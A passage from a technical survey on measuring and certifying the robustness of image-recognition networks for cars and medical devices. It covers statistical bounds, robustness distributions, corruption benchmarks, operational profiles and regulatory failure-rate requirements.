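This takes 10,000 forward passes. If the result is near 90%, a less cautious formula gives a margin of only 0.6 points. A zero-failure test needs 22 draws per image even at κ = α = 10%, or 220,000 in total. Its lower bound still cannot exceed 73.6%. Testing more perturbations of the same images reduces the error only a little, because part of the error comes from the choice of images.

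*PRBench* contains nearly this measurement. At a noise radius of 0.03, close to 8/255, its figures imply a tower robustness of at least 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the PGD network. Mu and Lim's lower bounds, however, ranked PGD training above ordinary training. The two studies used different networks, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either ranking is wrong, but loose bounds can easily rank two networks in the wrong order.

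Mu and Lim's case for their exact binomial test also contains a mistake. In their example, 2 of 30 draws are failures and κ = 1%. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.9967, so there is no evidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. The Agresti–Coull approximation gives a lower limit of 1.53% for the failure rate. Mu and Lim conclude that the approximation rejects a claim that the exact test does not.

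However, the two calculations look at opposite tails. A lower limit of 1.53% is evidence that the failure rate is above 1%. The exact test in that direction asks how likely 2 or more failures would be if the rate were 1%:

1 − 0.99^30 − 30 · 0.01 · 0.99^29 ≈ 0.036

At α = 5%, we therefore conclude from either method that the failure rate is above 1%. The exact test is still the sensible choice for rare failures, but it shows no advantage in this example.

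### What an average hides

An average failure rate of 1% can describe two different networks. Network A fails on 1% of the perturbations of every input, while network B fails on every perturbation of 1% of the inputs and never on the rest.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Tower robustness | 99% | 99% |
| Inputs with p(x) ≤ 1% | 100% | 99% |
| Inputs with p(x) ≤ 0.1% | 0% | 99% |

If the noise changes independently from one camera frame to the next, a car with network A can correct most errors by comparing several frames, but a car with network B would misread certain signs in every frame. Tower robustness cannot distinguish these networks, and the share of inputs within a tolerance ranks them differently depending on κ.

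The ordinary ResNet-18 from *PRBench* lies between these extremes. Its average failure rate on correctly classified images is 2.36%. About 5% of these images fail more than 10% of the time, 6.5% more than 5% of the time, and 10.2% more than 1% of the time. Even if every other image failed at the highest rate these figures allow, the worst 5% would still account for almost half of all failures. An engineer could learn more from those images than from the average.

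*PRBench* also offers a composite score, which adds up accuracy, attack results, probabilistic robustness, the gap between training and test images, and training time. Zhang and colleagues first rescale each measure so that the worst network receives 0 and the best receives 1. With equal weights, adversarial training scores highest. But adding one very poor network would stretch the scale of a measure and could change how the other networks rank. Training time is also irrelevant to whether a finished network is safe to use.

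### Robustness distributions

The worst-case counterpart of the failure rate is the critical ε, the largest perturbation limit at which the network is robust around a given input. Robust accuracy at a fixed limit depends only on whether each input's critical ε is above that limit.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues studied the whole distribution of the critical ε across many inputs. They used 12 MNIST networks from earlier verification research, with up to 100 training and 100 test images for each, and left out any image that the network misclassified.

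A complete verifier determines only whether the network is robust at one chosen limit, so the study used a binary search over a grid of 200 limits from 0.001 to 0.399. This search tests the middle of the remaining range and discards half of it after each result. Because some queries take much longer than others, the study also ran several at once. If the network proves robust at one limit, the search can cancel any query at a smaller one. When a query timed out, the study kept the largest limit with a proof as a conservative value.

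The distributions show how much a ranking can depend on ε. At ε = 0.012, the network net was robust on all of its correctly classified training images, and relu_4_1024 was robust on 93% of its own. At ε = 0.04, net was robust on 49% and relu_4_1024 on 66%. An assessor who tested only one of these values would not see that the order reverses.

Obtaining this information takes a lot of computation. A simple binary search needed about 13 queries and 2.8 hours of processor time per image, with a limit of one hour per query. At that rate, 100 images would take about 280 hours on one processor core, and the whole MNIST test set over three years. Running two queries at a time cut the waiting time from 2.7 to 1.9 hours per image, but increased the processor time to 3.5 hours.

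Bosman and colleagues could not always get a reliable distribution for larger networks. They also tested networks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, but complete verification required too much computation for some of them, which left loose bounds on the critical ε. For a camera-based driving system, the full distribution therefore cannot yet be computed in most cases, although attacks can give upper bounds on each value.

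### The robustness margin

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, proposed in 2025 to summarise the distribution by one of its lower quantiles. The user chooses a permitted share σ of non-robust inputs, such as 5%. The robustness margin ε_σ is then the perturbation limit that satisfies

P( critical ε < ε_σ ) = σ

With σ = 5%, the network is worst-case robust on 95% of correctly classified inputs for changes up to ε_σ. Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that engineers find it easier to choose a permitted error share than a pixel distance, because quality control already uses such shares. This seems right, but someone still has to decide whether the resulting ε_σ is large enough for the sensor.

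The 5% quantile of the critical ε can distinguish between networks that have the same average. If half the inputs to a network had a critical ε of 0.001 and the other half 0.199, the average would be 0.1, the same as for a network with 0.1 on every input. The 5% quantile would be 0.001 for the first network and 0.1 for the second. But the quantile doesn't show how fragile the inputs below it are.

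The paper gives two ways to estimate the margin from a sample of n inputs. The non-parametric method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It sorts the critical ε values and uses the fact that the number of values below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability σ. For n = 100, σ = 5% and 95% confidence, the interval should run from the smallest value to the 11th smallest.

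The published formula starts the interval one place too high, at the second smallest value. That value lies above the true quantile 3.7% of the time, but a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% on each side. The error makes the network look slightly more robust than the data support.

The parametric method assumes that the critical ε has a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. For σ = 5%, the estimate is

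ε_σ = exp( μ − 1.645·s )

where μ and s are the average and standard deviation of the logarithms. A noncentral t distribution, which accounts for the error in both, gives the confidence interval.

To compare the methods, the team took critical ε values for about 1,000 images on each of three MNIST networks and repeatedly drew samples of 10 to 850. The parametric method needed about 100 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, and the non-parametric method needed at least 200. With too little data, both usually gave overlapping intervals rather than ranking the networks wrongly. However, with fewer than 20 images, the non-parametric method often found a difference between two equally robust networks.

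At 2.8 hours per image, comparing two networks takes about 560 processor hours with the parametric method and 1,130 with the other method. The team suggests adding images gradually and stopping once the networks' intervals no longer overlap. This saves computation, but unless the intervals are adjusted for repeated checking, the stopping rule is invalid for the same reason as in repeated binomial tests.

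The saving from the parametric method depends on the distribution being log-normal. Bosman and colleagues found no significant departure from log-normality for 11 of their 12 ordinary networks, but a test on about 100 images reveals little about the lowest few per cent, where the margin lies. Most of their adversarially trained networks were not log-normal. An assessor is likely to be interested in these networks, so the non-parametric method is the safer default. However, the parametric intervals agreed with the large-sample result for all three networks in the comparison, including the one that had failed the log-normal test.

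A deployment decision usually needs only a lower bound on ε_σ, which is simpler to find. With 59 random inputs, the smallest critical ε among them is at most ε_σ for σ = 5%, with 95% confidence. This is the zero-failure rule applied to whole inputs instead of random perturbations. Finding the 59 critical values takes about 170 processor hours on these networks. For σ = 0.1%, it takes 2,995 inputs and nearly a year on one core. If the required ε is known, the assessor can run one query per input at that ε instead of finding each critical ε.

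The measure leaves out misclassified inputs, so it needs to be reported alongside accuracy, as the *PRBench* scores do. The 12 networks in Bosman and colleagues' study ranged from 75.7% to 99.6% accuracy on test images, and a network at the lower end could still have a good margin.

Two networks with the same distribution can also be fragile on different images. Bosman and colleagues ranked the test images by critical ε for each network and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For net and relu_4_1024 it was 0.13. If a supplier replaces a network with one that has the same score, the assessor should therefore re-test the most important inputs, such as stop signs.

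## Do the tested perturbations match those met in use?

Suppose a verifier proves a network robust on every test image against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The proof is exact, but it gives no information about the failure rate in fog, because fog changes an image far more than that. An assessor who treats the proof as evidence about foggy roads makes an error of unknown size, which only data about fog can measure.

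### Ordinary changes and pixel limits

Even mild sensor noise can exceed the usual limits. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) imitates differences between CT scanners, partly by adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 or 25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. With the weaker noise, about 42% of pixels change by more than 8 levels, so a noisy scan practically never stays within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Another setting multiplies the brightness by 0.8, which lowers a pixel value of 200 to 160 but leaves every organ visible.

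Raising ε enough to include these images would also include patterns that no scanner produces. Durand and colleagues found the same problem with camera movement. A few parameters, like those PRoA uses for rotation and blur, describe changes in brightness, focus and viewpoint better than ε does.

Sensor faults are even less like small changes to each pixel. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) tests driving systems with blacked-out camera images and with partial or complete loss of LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance. In medicine, the appropriate perturbations depend on the type of scan. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) uses speckle noise for ultrasound, Poisson noise for X-rays, and both Rician noise and motion artefacts for MRI.

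### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark applies a fixed list of realistic changes to a test set. The best known is ImageNet-C, which *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes as 75 corruptions covering noise, blur, weather and digital distortion. There are 15 types of corruption, each at five severity levels. Testing 10,000 images on all of them takes 750,000 forward passes, which is very little computation compared with a proof. The benchmark gives an accuracy for each setting but no guarantee about the worst case.

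Software-generated fog may not affect a network the way real fog does. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked this for networks that segment street scenes. They compared each network's score under synthetic corruptions at severity 3 with its score on ACDC, a set of real driving photographs taken in bad conditions.

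| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 types | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers do not need to photograph such conditions. Scores in synthetic fog account for only about 12% of the variation between networks in real fog. The poor match for night is unsurprising, since the brightness corruption makes images lighter. A high correlation shows only that the same networks tend to do well in both tests, not that they fail at the same rate in both. Synthetic corruptions are useful for comparing candidate networks early on, but estimating a failure rate requires real images.

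### Five detectors in real bad weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors (networks that draw a box around each object and name its class) on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night from the ACDC dataset. The test has no severity levels, so it groups drizzle with heavy rain.

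The table gives the mAP50 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. A detection is correct if its class is right and its box overlaps the true box enough.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.317 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.505 | 0.514 | 0.316 |
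| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.608 | 0.425 | 0.461 | 0.256 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.600 | 0.452 | 0.470 | 0.278 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.181 | 0.211 | 0.104 |

Scores fall by 50% to 63% at night. However, mAP50 gives cars, people, buses and trucks equal weight, and the night images contain 2,000 cars but only 22 trucks. YOLO11m's score drops by 91% for trucks and 22% for cars. Weighting each class by how often it appears at night would reduce the overall fall from 54% to 26%. Equal weights may still be right if missing a truck is especially dangerous, but the assessor should choose them deliberately.

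Mahin and colleagues took their clear images and their bad-weather images from different collections, so the roads and cameras differ as well as the weather. The design therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the weather, although they say it does. Three detectors score higher in fog than in clear weather, which suggests that the bad-weather scenes, which come from ACDC, are easier in some other way. If so, the true effect of the weather is larger than the table shows. Clear images from the same roads and cameras as the bad-weather images would separate the effect of the weather from that of the roads and cameras.

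The team also ranks the detectors by the share of their clear-weather score that they keep in bad conditions. Faster R-CNN comes first with 80%, compared with 75% for YOLO11m. But YOLO11m scores higher in every condition, and Faster R-CNN keeps a larger share partly because its clear-weather score is lower, so a buyer should compare the scores themselves.

### Brain scans and changes of scanner

*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tests a network that outlines brain tumours in MRI scans. The experiment applies artificial changes of known strength to 271 scans that were not in the network's training data.

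| Change | Settings |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5%, 10% and 20% of the standard deviation of brain intensity |
| Bias field, an uneven brightness across the scan | Peak change of 30%, 50% and 80% |
| Blur | Standard deviation of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 voxel |
| Gamma, which lightens or darkens the mid-tones | Exponents of 0.8 and 1.25 |

With the unaltered scans, this makes twelve conditions. The reference outline of the tumour stays the same throughout, so any change in the score comes from the alteration. But each setting uses a single random draw for all 271 scans, so the results cannot show how much the score varies between draws. The researchers chose the maximum severity by looking at previews, not by measuring scanners. They call the test a proxy for differences in acquisition and say it cannot replace validation on new groups of patients.

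*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) compares real scans from different scanners, only some of which have the same characteristics as the reference data. Because small lesions are harder to find, the researchers compared scans with similar amounts of damaged tissue. Otherwise, a hospital whose patients had smaller lesions would seem to have a worse scanner. They scored the results with Dice, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

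Even the best methods did much worse on unfamiliar scanners when lesions were large. The gap was narrower for small lesions, where scores were already lower, so an average over all patients would understate the scanner's effect on scores for large lesions. Methods that detect anomalies by reconstructing the scan were more sensitive to the scanner than methods that compare learned features. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) cites a study by Mårtensson and colleagues that also found major losses in performance when scanners and protocols differed from the training data.

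### Attack scores as a guide to weather

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found no correlation between object detectors' scores under attack and their scores under corruptions such as weather, so it does not support using attack tests in place of corruption tests for detectors. Accuracy on unaltered images did correlate strongly with the corruption score. The study covers 76 segmentation networks and 61 detectors, with attacks of 20 steps and corruptions at severity 3. The corruption score is each network's worst result over all corruption types. The researchers caution that all the detectors had very low corruption scores, which makes any correlation hard to see.

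For segmentation, ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 made almost every network fail completely, so the networks could not be ranked. ℓ2 attacks gave a positive correlation, which the paper calls "not strong" in the text but strong in its summary table.

*RESBev* (2026) allows a small comparison with severity levels. It tests four networks that turn camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings, and scores them by the percentage overlap between the predicted and true maps. The attack, C&W, uses gradients to find small changes.

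| Network | Unaltered | Attack, average | Snow, level 1 | Snow, level 2 | Snow, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 46.70 | 17.56 | 32.85 | 27.09 | 24.39 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.70 | 11.43 | 22.85 | 16.76 | 12.59 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.80 | 5.97 | 21.23 | 16.56 | 10.45 |
| LSS | 33.03 | 8.78 | 17.69 | 8.34 | 4.76 |

SimpleBEV scores best on unaltered images but loses 59% of its score at the lowest snow level, while BEVFormer loses 30%. Ranking the networks by their attack scores correctly puts BEVFormer first in snow but swaps the last two. The ranking on unaltered images swaps the first two instead, so it is equally close to the ranking in snow. Four networks are too few to settle the question, but attack scores are no substitute for a corruption test, which takes little compute anyway.

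### The operational profile

A corruption test gives one failure rate per condition. To combine them, the assessor needs an operational profile, an estimate of how often each condition occurs in use. A list of scenarios is insufficient for an autonomous vehicle, as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out, because the assessment also needs their probabilities. If condition i makes up a share w_i of use and the network fails on a share p_i of inputs in that condition, the overall failure rate is

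w_1·p_1 + w_2·p_2 + ... + w_n·p_n

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply this formula to very small conditions. They divide the input space into cells that should each contain only one true class. They estimate each cell's failure rate by random sampling, and its share of use from the density of the available data. For images, they compress the data to 8 or 16 dimensions and test only the most frequent cells.

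| Data | Error on test set | Average over cells | Weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Weighting raises the failure rate for the points because the errors lie near the border between the classes, where the data is dense. On MNIST, weighting cuts the rate by about two thirds. The MNIST estimate took 0.43 seconds for each of 170,000 cells, or about 20 hours if the cells are run one after another.

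Zhao and colleagues' weakest step is to take the network's most common prediction as the true class in cells without labelled data. A network that is wrong throughout such a cell then appears to make no errors, as they acknowledge. Their upper bound for the points is also doubtful. The formula gives a 97.5% bound of about 0.9% from the variance in their table, but they report 0.49%. Their figure would be correct only if the value listed as a variance is a standard deviation.

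Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use broader conditions such as "rainy night", which engineers can interpret more easily. They tested a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K images. It found 65.3% of people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. They treat this condition mainly as one that needs more data, but the evidence of a weakness is stronger than that suggests. The exact 95% interval for 5 of 22 is about 8% to 45%, well below 65.3%. However, this interval assumes independent cases, and several of the 22 people may appear in the same image.

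Their weighted average equals the unweighted one, 65.3%, because they took the weights from the test images themselves. Weighting changes the estimate only when the weights come from the place where the car will drive.

### How the profile can reverse a choice

Suppose network J fails on 1% of inputs by day and 12% at night, while network K fails on 2% by day and 6% at night. A shuttle bus does 5% of its driving at night, and a delivery van does 40%.

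| | Network J | Network K |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle bus | 0.95 · 1% + 0.05 · 12% = 1.55% | 0.95 · 2% + 0.05 · 6% = 2.2% |
| Delivery van | 0.6 · 1% + 0.4 · 12% = 5.4% | 0.6 · 2% + 0.4 · 6% = 3.6% |

Network J is better for the bus and network K for the van. They are equal when night driving makes up about 14% of use. If the buyer knows only that the share is between 5% and 40%, K is the safer choice, because it is at most 0.65 points worse than J and can be up to 1.8 points better.

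The detectors in the study by Mahin and colleagues show the same effect. YOLOv8n scores higher than Faster R-CNN in clear weather and slightly lower on average across the four bad conditions. If those four conditions are equally common, Faster R-CNN has the higher weighted average score only when clear days make up less than about 23% of use. That figure is a rough guide, because mAP50 is not a failure rate.

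*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same dependence in language models. Changing the mix of two reading tasks clearly changed the estimated reliability of OpenAI's 4-o model but had little effect on that of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. A network with similar failure rates in all conditions is easier to assess because an error in the profile matters less.

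### For and against worst-case testing

An operational profile helps little against an attacker, who can choose the rarest condition every time. Gupta and Passerone report that printed patches and stickers are among the most common physical attacks on vision systems. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested road scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its examples of extreme disagreement between detection models include an adversarially altered stop sign in clear weather under a high sun. A weather-based profile would have classed this scene as easy. The simulation does not show how often such a sign would fool a real car.

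Worst-case testing can also guard against mistakes in the profile. If engineers have never recorded a certain kind of glare, its estimated frequency is zero, so it does not count toward the weighted failure rate. A worst-case result still covers the glare if the perturbation set includes it.

The usual limits on pixel changes don't cover stickers. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels covers only 0.8% of an image of 224 × 224 pixels, but it can turn white pixels black, so a proof for changes of up to 4/255 in every pixel doesn't apply to it. An assessor worried about stickers needs a perturbation set that limits the area of the change and allows any colour inside it.

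The objection to worst-case testing is that it can reject a good system over inputs that never occur. Suppose sensor noise causes an error with a probability of 10^(−15) per frame, independently each time. A camera running at 30 frames per second would meet the error about once in a million years, but a complete verifier would still report the network as non-robust. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that searching for worst cases wastes the testing budget on unrealistic or very rare inputs, and proposes looking for adversarial examples that are likely to occur in use.

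This argument works well for noise and weather, which nobody designs to make the network fail, but poorly for road signs, since anyone can put a sticker on one. A car encounters both kinds of change, so its assessors need a worst-case test for changes that an attacker could make and a weighted failure rate for everything else. Strangers have fewer opportunities to alter images from a hospital scanner on a closed network, so the weighted rate matters more there.

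### From a classifier error to a system failure

A single wrong prediction rarely causes an accident by itself. Some errors are harmless. Zhao and colleagues note that reading a red light as green threatens safety, while reading green as red only affects performance. Other errors disappear when the system combines several predictions.

A car's camera captures the same sign in many frames. Suppose the network misreads 10% of frames and the system uses the majority reading from five frames. If the errors are independent, the system misreads only about 0.9% of signs. But if the cause lasts for all five frames, as dirt on the lens or a sticker does, the system can still misread 10%. The detector in the study by Herd and colleagues missed 34.7% of people, but this is not the chance of missing a person altogether, since a camera usually captures each person many times. Measuring that chance would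 require video and a record of how long each person stays undetected.

A second sensor helps only if it fails at different times. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, the simulated fog, rain and snow degrade the camera and the LiDAR together, while night affects only the camera. Suppose that fog makes up 5% of driving, and that each sensor misses 40% of objects in fog and 1% otherwise. Each then misses 2.95% overall. Multiplying these rates suggests that both miss the same object 0.09% of the time. Even if the sensors fail independently within each type of weather, the true figure is

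0.05 · 0.4 · 0.4 + 0.95 · 0.01 · 0.01 ≈ 0.81%

This is about nine times as high, and nearly all of it comes from fog. The assessor should therefore measure joint failures in each condition before applying the profile.

False alarms can also make a system fail. At night, Faster R-CNN found 69% of cars and YOLOv8m only 55%, but 82% of Faster R-CNN's car detections were wrong, compared with 24% for YOLOv8m. A car that brakes for each false detection could be hit from behind. Raising the confidence threshold would remove some false alarms, but the detector would miss more cars. The right balance depends on what the rest of the system does with the detections.

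Another safeguard is to hand over control when conditions fall outside the range the network was designed for. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the wider system responsible for passing only suitable inputs to the network, which requires the system to detect bad images. *DRIVE-C* (2026) tests a model that predicts the quality of driving images under 12 corruptions at five severity levels. Its predictions correlated well with severity for underexposure (0.77) but not for sensor noise (−0.16). A car that relied on this model might therefore hand over control at dusk but keep driving with a noisy sensor.

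A radiologist may notice that the network's outline misses part of a tumour. But radiologists disagree about where a tumour ends, as *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* points out, so their review cannot catch every error. A blurred scan makes the edge harder to find for both the network and the radiologist. Testing the two together on degraded scans would show how many of the network's errors the radiologist misses.

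## What do safety rules require of a robustness test?

Laws and standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices require manufacturers to show that an AI component is robust. None of the main texts prescribes a robustness metric or a maximum failure rate for a neural network, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify both. Older safety standards set numerical limits on dangerous failures per hour, but these limits do not translate directly into a tolerance κ.

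### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It defines robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and providers may use backup systems and fail-safe plans to achieve it. The article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity and requires providers to take measures against them where appropriate. A test with fog or sensor noise therefore mainly addresses the robustness requirement, while a test with an adversarial attack such as AutoAttack mainly addresses the cybersecurity requirement.

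The EU AI Act does not define the appropriate level of robustness. It requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and Article 13 requires providers to state the tested level of robustness in the instructions for use. A hospital can then find out how a provider tested its product, but it cannot compare two products if one provider reports accuracy under attack and the other reports accuracy under random noise.

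These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in road traffic management. The date was August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covered, which in the 2024 text include medical devices. The Commission proposed a delay because the supporting technical standards were not ready. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month.

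Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the existing vehicle and aviation laws.

### ISO standards for neural networks and road vehicles

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, describes statistical, formal and empirical methods but sets no requirements. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, cites its definition of robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no network can literally do.

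Part 2, from 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties. The user supplies the property and the range of inputs, so a proof for changes of 1/255 per pixel could follow the method as faithfully as one for 8/255. ISO has also been working on a third part, on statistical methods, which would be the most relevant to an assessor who uses κ and α.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a programming error. A detector can miss a pedestrian in fog without either fault. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The manufacturer sets a criterion for acceptable remaining risk and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of hours of driving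 without a hazardous event.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts this approach to AI. Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, then use evidence to argue that the component meets them. The document sets no minimum robustness score. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard.

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) had earlier proposed several metrics for driving networks. One takes the largest drop in the network's confidence when each image undergoes a list of changes, such as rotation or the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and averages these drops over the test set. In the paper's example, FGSM lowers the probability of "car" from 0.91 to 0.69, so that image contributes −0.22.

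Another of their metrics counts the pairs of driving conditions that occur together in the data. Three kinds of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes give 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 pairs. Two photographs with no condition in common cover six of these, and a well-chosen third raises the number to nine. A third metric weights errors by severity, with the heaviest penalty for mistaking a pedestrian for background. Engineers can use these metrics to find where to improve a network or its data, but Cheng and colleagues set no pass level for any of them.

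### FDA guidance for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients, reporting results for subgroups with confidence intervals, and planning how to monitor performance after release. If the subgroups include scanner models, these results would reveal the kind of performance gap found in brain imaging studies. The draft also lists inputs altered to deceive the model among the cybersecurity risks. FDA guidance is not binding, and this draft sets no minimum robustness score.

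Separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, lets a manufacturer get advance approval for planned changes to a model. The manufacturer's plan for these changes must include acceptance criteria for the updated versions. The manufacturer proposes the criteria and the FDA reviews them, so two similar devices can have different criteria.

### The failure-rate bands of IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) in its 2010 edition. Each level limits the average number of dangerous failures per hour for a function that works continuously or is needed more than once a year. For a function needed less often, such as an emergency shutdown, the level limits the probability that the function fails when needed.

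| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^(−6) to 10^(−5) | 10^(−2) to 10^(−1) |
| SIL 2 | 10^(−7) to 10^(−6) | 10^(−3) to 10^(−2) |
| SIL 3 | 10^(−8) to 10^(−7) | 10^(−4) to 10^(−3) |
| SIL 4 | 10^(−9) to 10^(−8) | 10^(−5) to 10^(−4) |

The bands apply to a complete safety function, including its sensors, computer and actuators. Engineers calculate the rate from random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out. For design faults, which include software errors, the standard prescribes development and checking techniques that become stricter at higher levels. A neural network's mistakes are design faults in this sense, because the same input always produces the same error and only the arrival of such inputs is random.

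Aviation has a comparable figure of 10^(−9) per operating hour for the most severe failures. Levy and Katz cite it to support measuring a network's failure probability, and point out that manufacturers already calculate the mean time between failures for jet engines. However, engine makers can count failures across a fleet, whereas RoMA estimates the probability of an error per random perturbation. Aviation also treats software differently from engines. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for it.

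### From failures per hour to errors per decision

Let f be the number of decisions per second, p the probability that a decision is wrong, and h the probability that a wrong decision causes a dangerous failure. If errors are independent, the number of dangerous failures per hour is

λ = 3,600 · f · p · h

At ten decisions a second, the network makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If every error is dangerous, a limit of λ = 10^(−8) dangerous failures an hour allows an error probability per decision of p = 10^(−8)/36,000, or about 2.8 × 10^(−13).

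This figure depends heavily on how the rest of the system handles errors. Suppose the car takes the majority reading from each group of five frames, so that only three or more errors in a group are dangerous. There are 7,200 groups in an hour, and the probability of failure in each must be no more than about 1.4 × 10^(−12). Let p be the probability of an error in a single frame. If errors are independent, the probability of three errors in a group is about 10p³, so p can be as high as 5.2 × 10^(−5). If an error always lasts for the whole group, p must stay below 1.4 × 10^(−12).

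| Assumption | Highest permitted error rate per decision |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and all are dangerous | 2.8 × 10^(−13) |
| Errors are independent and one in 1,000 is dangerous | 2.8 × 10^(−10) |
| Majority of five frames, independent errors | 5.2 × 10^(−5) |
| Majority of five frames, errors last for all five | 1.4 × 10^(−12) |

The permitted rates for the two majority systems differ by a factor of almost 40 million, although the network, the camera and the safety limit are the same. An assessor must therefore measure how errors cluster in time before deriving a limit for the network.

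Even a well-founded limit on p does not give a value for κ, because κ applies to each input separately and p is an average over everything the car meets. Suppose that nearly all inputs satisfy κ = 2.8 × 10^(−13), but one in a million does not, and the network fails on it half the time. The average error rate is then about 5 × 10^(−7). If every error is dangerous, the car fails dangerously once every 56 hours on average, which is 1.8 million times the permitted rate. A test set of 10,000 images would probably contain no such input.

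### How long a failure-free test must last

The zero-failure rule also works for hours of operation. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of T hours without one is e^(−λT), so the required test length is

T = ln(1/α) / λ

For λ = 10^(−8) and α = 5%, the test takes about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years. For the aviation figure of 10^(−9), the test takes ten times as long.

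Butler and Finelli (1993) pointed out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, where they also considered redundant programs written by separate teams. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But engineers can confirm independence only by observing how often the programs fail together. Joint failures should be so rare that measuring their rate would take about as much testing as the redundancy was meant to avoid. Two networks trained on the same images are especially likely to fail together.

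Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which updates a degree of belief as evidence arrives. If the assessor starts with no information about the failure rate and the system runs for T hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. An assessor who expects it to run much longer than that must already have had strong reasons to trust it before the test.

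*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would require only 3.9 million miles without one.

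A large fleet can cover such distances after launch, but the manufacturer has to decide whether to deploy before then. It is also unclear how much of the old mileage still counts after each software update. Retraining can change a network's response to every input, so it is safest to assume that the count restarts from zero.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

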